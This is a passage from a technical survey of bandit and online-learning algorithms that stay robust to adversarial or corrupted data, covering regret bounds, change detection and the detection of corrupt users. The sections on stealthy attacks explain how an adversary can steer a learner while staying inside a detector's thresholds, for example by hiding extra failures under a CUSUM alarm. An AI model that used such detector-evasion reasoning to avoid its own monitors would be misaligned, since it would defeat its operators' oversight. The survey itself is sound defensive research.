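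The best amount of exploration can depend on whether the operator cares about average regret or rare, large failures. In the million-round example, tripling the learner's exploration to 96/t raises its regret on random data from about 55 to 166. Against the adaptive adversary, the extra exploration prevents failures that add only about 21 to the expected regret, so an operator who cares about the average would not make this change. But against that adversary, the original learner has a regret of 17,500 in about one run in 840. An operator who worries about the worst run in a thousand would accept about 110 more regret on random data to avoid that.

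Rare large failures also occur without an adversary. Fan and Glynn studied how algorithms that match Lai and Robbins's lower bound exactly, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, perform on purely random data. For most continuous reward distributions, the probability that the regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a constant fraction of T. A regret above 10,000 in a million rounds would then occur in about one run in 10,000, ignoring lower-order factors. Expected regret still grows only as log T, so a logarithmic bound on it doesn't rule out such failures. The most likely cause is that the best arm does badly in its first few plays and the algorithm then rarely tries it again.

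More exploration makes these failures rarer too. Fan and Glynn show that if a UCB algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, their probability falls to about 1/x^(1+b). Doubling the exploration would reduce the one-in-10,000 chance to about one in 100 million.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out the best possible tradeoff between expected regret and the risk of a much larger regret. If a learner knows the horizon and accepts regret of order T^β instead of log T on random data, it can make the probability of a much larger regret fall roughly as e^(−T^β). They compare minimising only expected regret to choosing investments by expected return alone.

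These results support the cautious view when a single run matters, because a modest increase in exploration can prevent most large losses on random data. Protection against an adversary in nearly every run is harder to achieve in practice. SAO guarantees it, but its constants make it unusable at realistic horizons, and the exploration rule of Lee and colleagues contains a constant of 32,768. Tsallis-INF is simple and performs well in experiments, but it can't have this protection because its regret on random data is logarithmic.

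## Do the guarantees survive when the agent has context, memory and lasting effects?

The results so far concern a learner that chooses among fixed arms, knows nothing about the next visitor, and affects only its own loss by its choices. An agent usually has some information about the current case, and its actions change the situations it meets later. The guarantees for random and adversarial environments extend to such agents as long as the rules for how actions change the world stay fixed. If an adversary can change those rules too, low regret is not achievable in general.

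### Seeing every loss

Learning is easiest with full feedback, where the learner sees every arm's loss after each round. The standard algorithm is Hedge, which is Exp3 but uses the arms' actual total losses instead of importance-weighted estimates. With a learning rate of η = 2√(ln K / t) in round t, its regret is at most √(T ln K) for any sequence of losses.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, proved that the same algorithm, unchanged, already adapts to random data. With at least three arms and a gap of Δ between the best arm and the rest, its pseudo-regret is at most

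(4 ln K + 25) / Δ

This bound doesn't depend on the horizon. For ten arms and a gap of 0.1, it is 342 however long the run, while the worst-case bound is 1,517 at a million rounds and keeps growing.

The proof splits the run at about round 8 ln K / Δ² (round 1,842 in this example). Before that, noise dominates, and the worst-case bound limits the regret to about 65. Afterwards, the best arm's lead is very likely to be at least Δt/2, half its expected size. An inferior arm's probability is then at most e^(−Δ√(t ln K)), which is less than one in three million by round 10,000. These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all later rounds is finite. Under bandit feedback they couldn't shrink this fast, because the learner would have to keep playing inferior arms to learn about them.

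The decreasing learning rate is essential. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 0 and the others always have a loss of 1. If Hedge uses a constant rate tuned to the horizon, its regret still grows as √T, because the rate is so small that Hedge is slow to abandon the bad arms. Restarting with the doubling trick has the same problem. On random data, even a learner that knows the horizon therefore does better with the decreasing rate.

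With full feedback, Hedge also has a regret bound in the adversarial regime with a gap, a case Zimmert and Seldin left open for Tsallis-INF. If the best arm's lead in total loss is at least Δt at every round t from some round τ on, Hedge's regret is of order √(τ log K) + (log K + log(1/Δ))/Δ, which again stops growing with T.

Hedge can do poorly on one kind of easy problem. Suppose an inferior arm's losses equal the best arm's except in one round in a thousand, when they are 1 higher. The gap is only 0.001, but the comparison has almost no noise. Algorithms that adjust their learning rate to the observed losses can keep regret to order log K on such low-noise problems, whereas Mourtada and Gaïffas show that Hedge's regret can reach order √T. A bandit learner couldn't exploit the pattern, because it sees only one arm's loss each round.

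### Who controls the context?

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, the context, before it chooses an arm. A policy assigns an arm to every context, and regret compares the learner with the best policy. An adversary can therefore control the context as well as the rewards. For example, a spammer writes the message that the filter has to classify.

Most results for both environments assume that the adversary doesn't have this power. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits*, Kuroki, Rumi and colleagues (2024) study a setting where each context has d features and each arm's loss is a weighted sum of them. The weights may be fixed, partly corrupted or adversarial, but the contexts are always independent draws from one distribution, and the adversary must set the weights without knowing the next context. Their simpler algorithm, a form of follow-the-regularised-leader,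 has polylogarithmic regret if the weights are fixed and regret of order dK√T, up to logarithms, if they are adversarial. The best known lower bound in the adversarial case is √(dKT).

The opposite case, with arbitrary contexts and fixed weights, is also manageable. OFUL, an algorithm related to UCB1, keeps a region of plausible weights that is valid however the contexts are chosen. Its regret is of order dK log T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap over all contexts.

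If the adversary controls both the contexts and the rewards, the guarantee depends on how many policies the learner competes with. For example, suppose the context is a number between 0 and 1, and the policies are all rules that choose arm 1 below some threshold and arm 2 above it.

1. The adversary presents the midpoint of an interval, at first the whole range.
2. It flips a coin to decide which arm has a loss of 0 and which a loss of 1.
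3. It keeps the half of the interval whose thresholds would have chosen correctly, and repeats.

Every learner loses T/2 on average, while any threshold in the final interval loses nothing. Linear weights that change every round can produce these losses. Fixed weights can't, because the two arms would have nearly equal losses close to the threshold.

With only N possible thresholds, the adversary runs out of intervals after about log₂ N rounds, so low regret is possible for a finite list of policies. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(KT log N) against an adversary and K log N log T / Δ on random data. But the algorithm relies on Exp4, a version of Exp3 that keeps a weight for every policy. According to Kuroki and colleagues, covering the linear policies adequately takes about (T/(K²d))^(Kd)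 of them. For ten arms, five features and a million rounds, that means roughly 10¹⁶⁵ weights.

### Converting a worst-case algorithm

Dann and colleagues obtained that result with a general method that converts many algorithms designed only for adversarial losses into algorithms that work in both kinds of environment. The method picks one action as the candidate for best action, initially at random.

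1. In each round, choose between playing the candidate and letting the worst-case algorithm pick among the other actions. A two-armed relative of Tsallis-INF makes this choice.
2. Update the two options' totals with importance-weighted losses. Subtract from the worst-case algorithm's total a bonus equal to its regret bound given the feedback it has received.
3. Count how often the learner plays each action. If another action accounts for at least half the rounds since the last restart, and that period is at least twice as long as the one before, make it the candidate and restart.

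The bonus is needed because the worst-case algorithm learns only in rounds when the learner consults it. If the learner consults it once in 100 rounds, its regret bound is about ten times as large as it would be with feedback every round. Without the bonus, the learner might abandon the algorithm for poor performance caused only by too little data.

On random data, the learner eventually replaces a wrong candidate with the best action. Suppose its regret after t rounds is at most √(ct) for some constant c. If it played the best action at most half the time, its regret would be at least Δt/2, which is larger than √(ct) once t exceeds 4c/Δ². After that point, the best action must account for most plays, so step 3 makes it the candidate.

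From then on, the learner has a stronger regret bound of √(c n log T), apart from smaller terms, where n is the expected number of rounds in which it doesn't play the candidate. Since each of those rounds adds at least Δ to the regret, the self-bounding argument used for Tsallis-INF limits the regret to c log T / Δ. Here the bound needs its special form for only one action, not all of them. Against an adversary, each full period is at least twice as long as the one before, so the worst-case bounds for the periods add up to order √T.

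For linear bandits with K actions and d features, the recipe gives a regret bound of √(dT log K) against an adversary and d log K log T / Δ on random data. Lee and colleagues' test-and-switch algorithm had a second factor of log T in its random-data bound. Corruption of C adds only the square root of the product of C and the random-data bound. The recipe needs a single best action. Dann and colleagues say this requirement is real, because two tied actions can disrupt the restarts in step 3, whereas for Tsallis-INF it turned out to be a limitation of the proof.

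### Linear bandits in November 2026

A linear problem can be much easier than its smallest gap Δ suggests. Suppose actions A, B and C have features (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (1, 1), and the unknown weights are 0.3 and 0.5. The actions' mean losses are then 0.3, 0.305 and 0.8. Telling B from A by playing B takes on the order of log T / 0.005² plays, each adding 0.005 to the regret, for a total on the order of 200 log T. Playing C reveals the second weight in on the order of log T / 0.5² plays, each adding 0.5, for a total on the order of only 2 log T.

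Among such schemes, the one with the lowest regret defines a constant c*, and no learner that does well on every random problem can have long-run regret below c* log T. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret is of order c* log K log T on random data and √(dT log K) against an adversary. Lee and colleagues had already come close to c* log T by testing the data, but this is the first algorithm with a regret bound that depends on c* without such tests.

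Small gaps matter again when losses are corrupted. In the example, an adversary can hide A's advantage over B by altering losses by 0.005 per round, however little regret it takes to learn from C. Zhao and Tan prove that on some problems with a bounded c*, regret must be at least of order √(C/Δ), up to a ceiling of √T, where C now denotes the amount of corruption. The corruption term in their algorithm's regret grows as √C / Δ^(129/256), so its exponent of Δ is within 1/256 of the lower bound's.

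With infinitely many actions, the shape of the action set also matters. The second algorithm has logarithmic regret on random data if each action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. A set with a round boundary fails this condition, because near the best action the gap shrinks with the square of the distance. On one problem in the plane where the condition fails, corruption C of about √T forces regret of order C^(2/3), so no algorithm can guarantee regret of log T + √C there.

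### Actions that change the next state

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds lasting effects. In each of S states, the learner picks one of A actions, which determines its loss and the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities are called transitions. In most of this work, a round is an episode of H steps that always begins in the same state, so an action's effects last at most H steps. Regret compares the learner's loss with the loss of the best fixed policy in the states that policy would have visited.

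Treating every policy as a separate arm gives a useless guarantee even in small problems. Ten states and four actions already allow about a million policies, so over a million rounds the √(KT) regret bound is about a million, as large as the number of rounds. The learner has to use the fact that policies share states and transitions.

The guarantees survive when the transitions are unknown but fixed and only the losses are adversarial. Dann and colleagues' method has regret of order √(HS²A L* log⁴ T) against an adversary, where L* is the total loss of the best policy, and of order H²S²A log³ T / Δ on random data. But the guarantee is very weak in practice, because the adversarial bound also includes a term of order S⁵A² log² T log²(SAT). With ten states, four actions and a million episodes, that term is about 94 billion before any constant factor, far more than the learner could possibly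 lose.

Adversarial transitions are much worse. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, note that the amount of data a learner needs can then grow exponentially with H. A combination lock shows why. Each of 20 steps offers two actions, and only one secret sequence of actions leads to a low loss at the end. At every step, the learner is in one of two states, depending on whether all its actions so far were right. If the transitions are fixed, the learner can use the states to find the sequence one step at a time. If the adversary instead swaps the two states' names at random at every step of every episode, the learner can't learn anything from the states and has only the final loss to go on. It then faces a bandit problem with 2²⁰ (about a million) arms. The policy that plays the secret actions in either state does well in every episode, so the learner's regret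 against it is large.

More feedback would solve the statistical problem but not the computational one. If the learner could see all the transitions and losses after each episode, Hedge over all A^S policies would have regret of order H√(TS log A). But with 40 states and two actions, Hedge would need about a trillion weights. An efficient algorithm for the general case is unlikely. An adversary can make the state record whether a running count is odd or even, and use random bits to decide at which steps an action changes it. To achieve low regret, the learner may then have to find a secret subset of the bits from noisy examples, a problem that cryptographers presume is intractable.

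Between these extremes, an adversary may alter the transitions in only some episodes. Dann and colleagues prove a bound for MDPs that grows with the square root of the corruption C, but it applies only when the transitions stay fixed. They compare it with G-COBE, an earlier procedure that tolerates altered transitions and has regret of order polylog(T)/Δ + C, where Δ is the gap. With C = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, corruption adds about 10,000 to G-COBE's bound, whereas a term of √(C/Δ) would add about 300.

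### Worlds that are partly random and partly arbitrary

Liu and colleagues call an environment hybrid if some of its features are fixed and the rest may change arbitrarily. They explain what makes one learnable in terms of averages. An adversary who picks a model at random in each round can imitate the average of those models. The average of several loss functions is another loss function, so the adversary gains nothing new. But averaging several sets of transitions over whole episodes can give a process that no MDP describes, as in the combination lock, where the average hides the learner's progress.

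They measure difficulty with the decision-estimation coefficient, or DEC. It takes the regret of a round, subtracts the information gained divided by a parameter η, and asks how small the learner can keep the result in the worst case. For fixed transitions and arbitrary losses, they bound the regret by

log(number of policies × number of possible transition rules) / η + T · DEC

The DEC here is the one for the purely random problem. In many problems it is at most ηD for some constant D. Choosing η to balance the terms then gives 2√(T · D · log(...)), with the same logarithm as above. Adversarial losses therefore add little to the statistical difficulty. But the result doesn't give a logarithmic rate on random data. The algorithm must also store a probability for every pair of policy and transition rule and solve a hard optimisation problem in every round.

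*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead gives each arm a credal set, which is a set of possible outcome distributions. In each round, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. The learner knows the form of these sets but not the constants in it. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights daily. The average number of trips out of one neighbourhood is fixed, but how they divide between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The learner can estimate the average total but must allow for any division between the two destinations.

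This freedom requires a weaker notion of regret, which compares the learner's loss with the best loss that any arm can guarantee rather than the loss the best arm would have had. Suppose arm 1 has an expected loss anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and arm 2 always has a loss of 0.5. A learner that always plays arm 2 has no regret in this sense, even if arm 1's loss was 0.2 in every round and the ordinary regret is 0.3T. With finitely many arms, Exp3 already meets the weaker standard. The framework is useful when there are infinitely many arms and the losses don't vary smoothly between them. For credal sets defined by linear constraints, Kosoy proves that regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, and can be logarithmic when a suitably defined gap is positive.

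Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. The algorithm keeps a set of outcomes it treats as possible and plays the arm with the best worst case, penalizing outcomes outside the set rather than ruling them out. It stays with that arm until the average outcome is far enough outside the set, then enlarges the set. It can do this only about log T times. The algorithm doesn't learn about anything the adversary never does, but this causes no loss. Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, make finding the best arm NP-hard even when the constraints are known.

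*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to MDPs using a version of the DEC for credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the paper doesn't address computation.

The table omits constant factors and terms that grow more slowly with T. N is the number of policies, and polylog(T) stands for some power of log T.

| Setting | Random data | Adversarial data | Unresolved gap |
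|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback (Hedge) | log K / Δ | √(T log K) | Hedge misses low-noise problems that other algorithms exploit |
| Linear bandits, finite action set | c* log K log T | √(dT log K) | a factor of log K on random data; the exponent of Δ under corruption |
| Contextual bandits, N policies | K log N log T / Δ | √(KT log N) | running time grows with N |
| Linear contextual bandits, random contexts | polylog(T) / Δ | dK√T, up to logarithms | a factor of √(dK) against an adversary; no cover for adversarial contexts |
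| MDPs, fixed transitions | H²S²A log³ T / Δ | √(HS²A L* log⁴ T) | very large additive terms; needs a single best policy |
| MDPs, adversarial transitions | as above if nothing changes | exponential in H in the worst case | which restrictions on the adversary make learning feasible |
| Hybrid environments | √T | √T if only losses change | no logarithmic rate; no efficient algorithm |
| Imprecise bandits, linear constraints | log T with a positive gap | √T, up to logarithms, against the best guaranteed loss | efficient algorithms beyond special cases |

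## Can a learner detect the moment its inputs turn hostile?

An attack may begin after a long period of ordinary inputs. A learner that noticed the change could discard the suspect data or alert its operator. SAO's consistency checks are one attempt to detect such a change. Statisticians call the general problem sequential change detection, and much of their work on it comes from industrial quality control.

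In the basic model, observations come from one distribution up to an unknown round, the change point, and from another afterwards. After each observation, a detector either raises an alarm or waits. Its average run length is the mean number of rounds before a false alarm if the distribution never changes, and its false-alarm rate is 1 divided by that number. Its detection delay is the average number of rounds from the change to the alarm, for the worst possible change point.

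A more sensitive detector notices a change sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of noisy observations rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at round 500, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the detector raises the alarm 60 rounds after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at round 112.

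### The CUSUM statistic

The detector in that example is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which Page proposed in 1954, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. It scores each observation x by ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), where f₀(x) is the probability of x before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. The score is positive if x is more likely after the change. CUSUM adds up the scores but never lets the total W fall below zero:

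Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)))

It raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold. Before the change, the scores are negative on average, so without the floor at zero the total would keep falling and take a long time to recover after a change.

Suppose a service normally fails in 5% of rounds and its operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. A failure adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to W, and a success changes it by ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, so one failure outweighs about 12 successes. Once the failure rate reaches 10%, W rises by an average of 0.02065 per round, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the new distribution and the old one.

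A threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.21 keeps the average run length at 10,000 rounds or more. W then takes about 9.21 / 0.02065 = 446 rounds to reach the threshold, during which the service fails about 45 times instead of the usual 22. In general,

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Lorden and Lai proved that no detector can have a shorter delay than this in the limit of very long run lengths. The table applies the rule to other rises from 5%, each with a detector designed for that rise.

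| New failure rate | D | Delay, run length 10,000 | Delay, run length 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.0038 | 2,446 | 3,669 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 446 | 669 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 66 | 99 |
| 50% | 0.830 | 11 | 17 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay by only 50%. Small changes are much harder to detect, although the rule probably overstates their delay at these run lengths.

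### Tests that need no model of the data

CUSUM requires knowing the distributions before and after the change, but an operator rarely knows what an attack will look like. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) recommends conformal test martingales because CUSUM's assumptions about the two distributions are so strong. The martingales assume only that, without a change, the observations are equally likely to arrive in any order.

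The test first ranks each new observation among all those so far, breaking ties at random. The share ranked below it is its conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

Suppose a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this uniformity. One possible bet multiplies the capital by p + 1/2 each round, which pays off if new observations tend to be larger than old ones. While nothing changes, the factor averages 1, so the game is fair and the gambler's capital is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most that chance of ever being false, however long the run.

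This guarantee does not limit how long the alarm takes after a change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the standard version can be very slow. With the bet above, the logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.045 per round before the change, or about 452 over 10,000 rounds. The capital can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per round, so the alarm then comes more than 1,100 rounds after the change, even if every new observation is the largest yet. For a similar bet, the paper also proves that the delay is at least about 9% of the number of rounds before the change.

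They start a new gambler in every round and add up all the gamblers' capital, so that those who start around the change have no old losses to recover. The test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm if the starting stakes add up to at most 1, and guarantees an average run length if every stake is 1. In the second case, the delay approaches ln(average run length) / D, the same as for a CUSUM that is given both distributions. In simulations with a limited false-alarm probability, the new test was up to about 350 times faster than the standard one, and its advantage was largest when the change came late.

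The theory applies to changes that follow a long period without change. After an early change, the new observations soon outnumber the old ones and no longer look unusual, so such a test doesn't help if the inputs were hostile from the start.

### Bandits with change detectors

A bandit learner has less data to test, especially on arms that look bad, because algorithms like UCB1 rarely play them. If such an arm improves, the learner may need time proportional to T to collect enough new observations to detect the change.

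*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add a detector to almost any bandit algorithm for random losses.

1. At regular intervals, play every arm once, whatever the bandit algorithm recommends.
2. In all other rounds, follow the bandit algorithm, and let it learn only from these rounds.
3. Pass every observed loss to a separate detector for the arm that produced it.
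4. If any detector raises an alarm, erase all data and start again.

One suitable detector is the generalised likelihood ratio test. For every possible change point, it compares how well the arm's losses fit a single mean with how well they fit separate means before and after that point. It doesn't require either mean to be specified in advance.

The regret here compares the learner with the best arm in each round, a stricter standard than the best single arm overall. With K arms and N changes over T rounds, it is of order √(KNT log T), and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(KNT). To achieve regret of order √(KNT log T), the learner has to spend a share of about √(KN log T / T) of its rounds on forced exploration. Early versions had to know N to set this share. Huang and colleagues instead start with the share for one change and raise it after each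 alarm. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, found another schedule that doesn't require N.

For two arms and a million rounds, the starting rate is about 0.5% (taking the constant in the formula as 1), so the learner tests each arm once every 381 rounds. If the neglected arm's failure rate drops from 10% to 5%, a CUSUM designed for this change needs about 550 observations to detect it, which take about 210,000 rounds to collect. If all arms change at once, the learner doesn't need forced exploration, because the losses of the arm it is using reveal the change. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) attributes this last point to Mukherjee and Maillard.

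The forced plays add regret even if the environment never changes. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a hundred million rounds, they add about 3,000 units of regret, twice UCB1's bound for the whole run. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) lists forced plays as one of four sources of regret in such algorithms, along with ordinary exploration, detection delay, and false or missed alarms.

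The proof also requires changes to be at least on the order of √(T log T) rounds apart. When T is a million, that is about 3,700 rounds times a constant that grows as the changes get smaller. An adversary has no reason to space its changes that far apart. In simulations, the algorithm usually caught later changes even after missing one, but Huang and colleagues have no proof for this case.

Wei and Luo's MASTER, from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), has no such condition. It runs copies of a learning algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts if either of two tests fails, and its regret grows at the best possible rate for many kinds of problem. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli proved in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) that the tests can't fail in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds,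 or 143 billion for two-armed bandits, because their thresholds are higher than any value the data can produce. MASTER therefore restarts only on its own random schedule in any realistic run. In simulations, the simpler algorithms with change detectors did better.

### An alarm does not identify an attack

All these tests detect a change in the data, whatever its cause. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas say their test could detect a surge of negative reviews after a product failure. A competitor's fake reviews could produce the same data, and no test that uses only the reviews could then distinguish the two causes.

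The right response depends on the cause. If the product has become worse, the old reviews are out of date and the learner should start again, as the algorithms of Huang and colleagues do. If the new reviews are fake, restarting discards the genuine reviews and keeps the fake ones.

Monitoring a stream also differs from judging single inputs, which is what filters for AI agents do. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes conformal martingales as a complement to tests for unusual individual observations. For example, a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% is visible only in the stream, because each failure looks like any other.

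An adversary who knows the test can also stay just within its limits. With the CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a million rounds can include up to 72,400 failures without an alarm, because each further failure has to be offset by about 13 successes. The normal number is 50,000, so the adversary can hide about 22,400 extra failures, compared with a √T of 1,000. SAO's checks keep the damage close to √T because their tolerances shrink as data accumulate.

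### Stealthy attacks on bandits

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, asked whether a test can stop an attacker from steering a learner. Their attacker, like that of Jun and colleagues, steers the learner to an inferior target arm by changing the loss of the arm just played, and the total change must grow more slowly than T.

The test checks whether each arm's losses could all have come from one distribution. After every play of an arm, it computes a range, which is the arm's average loss plus or minus a margin of error that shrinks as the data grow. If an arm's ranges have no value in common, the test raises an alarm. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the learner chooses in advance. In simulations, the test detected the earlier attack of Jun and colleagues with high probability, because that attack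 makes an arm's later losses inconsistent with its first ones.

Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if its chance of detection is at most δ. Against UCB1 and ε-greedy, whether such an attack succeeds depends on the first loss the learner observes from the first arm it plays. If this loss is below the target arm's mean loss by more than the margin for a single observation, a stealthy attack fails with high probability. To make the first arm look worse than the target, the attacker would have to raise the first arm's average loss so much that the test would detect the attack. If the first loss isn't that low, a stealthy attack exists that very probably succeeds, with a total change of only order log T.

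The protection therefore depends on luck, and for many problems it is not available at all. In the simulations, with ten arms and a noise level of 0.1, the margin for one observation was about 0.36. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard noise level is 0.5. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 1.56, and no loss in that range can be so far below the target's mean. (The attacks in the theorems may push losses outside the range, so these results don't prove that an attacker limited to it would succeed.)

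The learner's own randomness matters too. For algorithms such as UCB1, whose regret stays low whenever the observed averages are accurate, a sufficiently good first observation gives similar protection. Wang and colleagues also constructed randomised algorithms that a stealthy attacker can almost always steer, even though they play inferior arms only about log T times on clean data. These algorithms were designed for the proof and aren't used in practice, but they show that good performance on random data, even with this test added, doesn't guarantee any protection against steering.

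### Finding corrupted users

Finding the source of false data can be more useful than finding when it began, because the operator can then block that source. In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) study a recommendation system in which a small share of users sometimes give false feedback and otherwise behave normally. They assume that users fall into groups whose members have identical tastes, that each round's user is drawn at random, and that the total corruption is limited.

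The method estimates each user's tastes in two ways. One estimate uses only that user's feedback and does not correct for corruption. The other pools the feedback of everyone who seems to belong to the same group and gives less weight to observations that are more likely to be corrupt. The method flags the user if the two estimates differ by more than chance and the corruption limit allow. Once the system has identified the groups, flagged users are very likely to be corrupt, but the method is not guaranteed to find every corrupt user.

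The experiments measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen corrupt user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Share of corrupt users | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 |
| Movielens | 10% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Amazon | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.840 |
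| Yelp | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 |

The corrupt users gave false feedback only in the first 20,000 rounds. Even after 200,000 rounds, the method was only somewhat better than guessing at identifying them on three datasets, and worse than guessing on Yelp. It is therefore better suited to finding corrupt users after an attack than to stopping one. The labels for Amazon and Yelp came from real data, but the false feedback was simulated on every dataset, so the results don't show how well the method would find real fraudsters.

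*Anomaly Detection in Networked Bandits* (Cheng and Maghsudi, 2025) assumes instead that the system knows how strongly users influence one another. An anomalous user is one whose tastes differ from what this network predicts by more than a fixed amount. With enough data, the method is very likely to find every such user and flag only a limited number of others. In tests with three anomalies among 50 simulated users and five among 100 Netflix users, it flagged almost no normal users, but it missed more of the anomalies in the Netflix data. A person with unusual tastes also meets this definition, so a flag does not prove bad intent. Cheng and Maghsudi leave to future work coordinated groups of bots, which could change the pattern of influence itself.

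### When is detection needed?

A learner that only has to do nearly as well as the best single arm doesn't need to detect anything, as Tsallis-INF shows. Learners that share data can also do well without identifying which of them are malicious. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), each learner is given only the maximum number of malicious neighbours it may have, yet the honest learners together do better than if each had run UCB1 alone.

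The best single arm can be a poor standard, however. Suppose that over a million rounds, advertisement A has a mean loss of 0.4 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, and B has the reverse. Either one loses about 500,000, so a learner with no regret does too. Switching from A to B at the halfway point would lose only about 400,000. To get most of that benefit, a learner has to forget old data, either when a detector signals a change or at a steady rate. Steady forgetting needs no detector, but Huang and colleagues note that the usual methods need a rough estimate of how many changes to expect.

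Detection is also necessary when the remedy is something other than choosing a different arm. If regret counts only genuine visitors, no learning rule can avoid worst-case regret proportional to the corruption C, but blocking the accounts responsible reduces C. An operator can block accounts while keeping a robust learner running, and can use alarms only to prompt a human review. A missed attack then leaves the learner's regret guarantee intact, and a false alarm takes some staff time but doesn't erase what the learner has learned.

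## What changes if the learner may decline to answer?

The learners described so far must choose an arm in every round, even when the data look suspicious. Many real systems can instead decline to decide. A spam filter can leave a doubtful message for a person to check, and a self-driving car can hand control to its driver. Researchers call this abstention and mostly study it in classification, where the learner labels inputs instead of choosing arms.

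In each round, the learner sees an input, such as a message, predicts its label (0 or 1) and then sees the correct label. It knows a class of possible rules, one of which labels every input correctly. The correct label reveals the loss of both answers, so the learner doesn't have to explore. The task's difficulty depends on who chooses the inputs.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1, and a message is spam if its score is at or above an unknown threshold. After a few rounds, the threshold must lie between the highest score seen on a harmless message and the lowest score seen on a spam message. The learner can misclassify only messages with scores in this interval.

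If the messages are random, mistakes soon become rare. Of the first n messages, only the highest-scoring harmless one and the lowest-scoring spam could have been uncertain if they had arrived last. Every order of arrival is equally likely, so the chance that the nth message is one of these two is at most 2/n. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to fewer than 19 expected mistakes.

An adversary can force far more mistakes by always sending the midpoint of the uncertain interval, as in the contextual bandit example. Over 10,000 rounds, a deterministic learner makes 10,000 mistakes and one that guesses at random makes about 5,000, even though a single threshold labels every message correctly.

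Two measures of a class of rules capture this difference. One is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if its rules can give the inputs every possible combination of labels. Thresholds shatter any single score but no pair, because no threshold labels the lower score spam and the higher one harmless, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. A learner can learn a class from random inputs exactly when the class's VC dimension is finite.

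The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which an adversary can choose inputs, each of which may depend on the labels of earlier ones, so that every possible sequence of labels fits some rule. It is also the number of mistakes an adversary can force, up to a constant factor. The midpoint strategy works for any number of rounds, so thresholds have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

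### A random stream with injected inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model between these two extremes. The adversary first chooses a correct rule and a distribution for the clean inputs. Each round then has three steps.

1. The adversary either lets chance draw a clean input or injects any input it likes. It must decide before seeing the draw.
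2. The learner sees the input and answers 0, answers 1 or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the input was clean or injected.

The adversary may inject any number of inputs into the stream, but it can't falsify their labels. The learner is penalized for mistakes on every input, but for abstaining only on inputs the adversary did not inject.

With thresholds, a learner can abstain on every score in the uncertain interval. It then makes no mistakes and abstains on an expected 2 ln T or so clean messages at most. Injected messages don't raise this bound, because they are correctly labelled and so can only narrow the interval.

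This cautious strategy fails for other simple classes. Suppose spam scores lie inside an unknown interval and no spam has arrived yet. Any new score could be spam, because the interval may be very short, so a learner that answers only when certain would abstain on every new score. A better learner assumes that a score between two harmless ones is also harmless. This assumption is wrong at most once, because the mistake reveals where the interval is. The general algorithms also take risks when a mistake would teach the learner a lot.

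### When the learner knows the clean distribution

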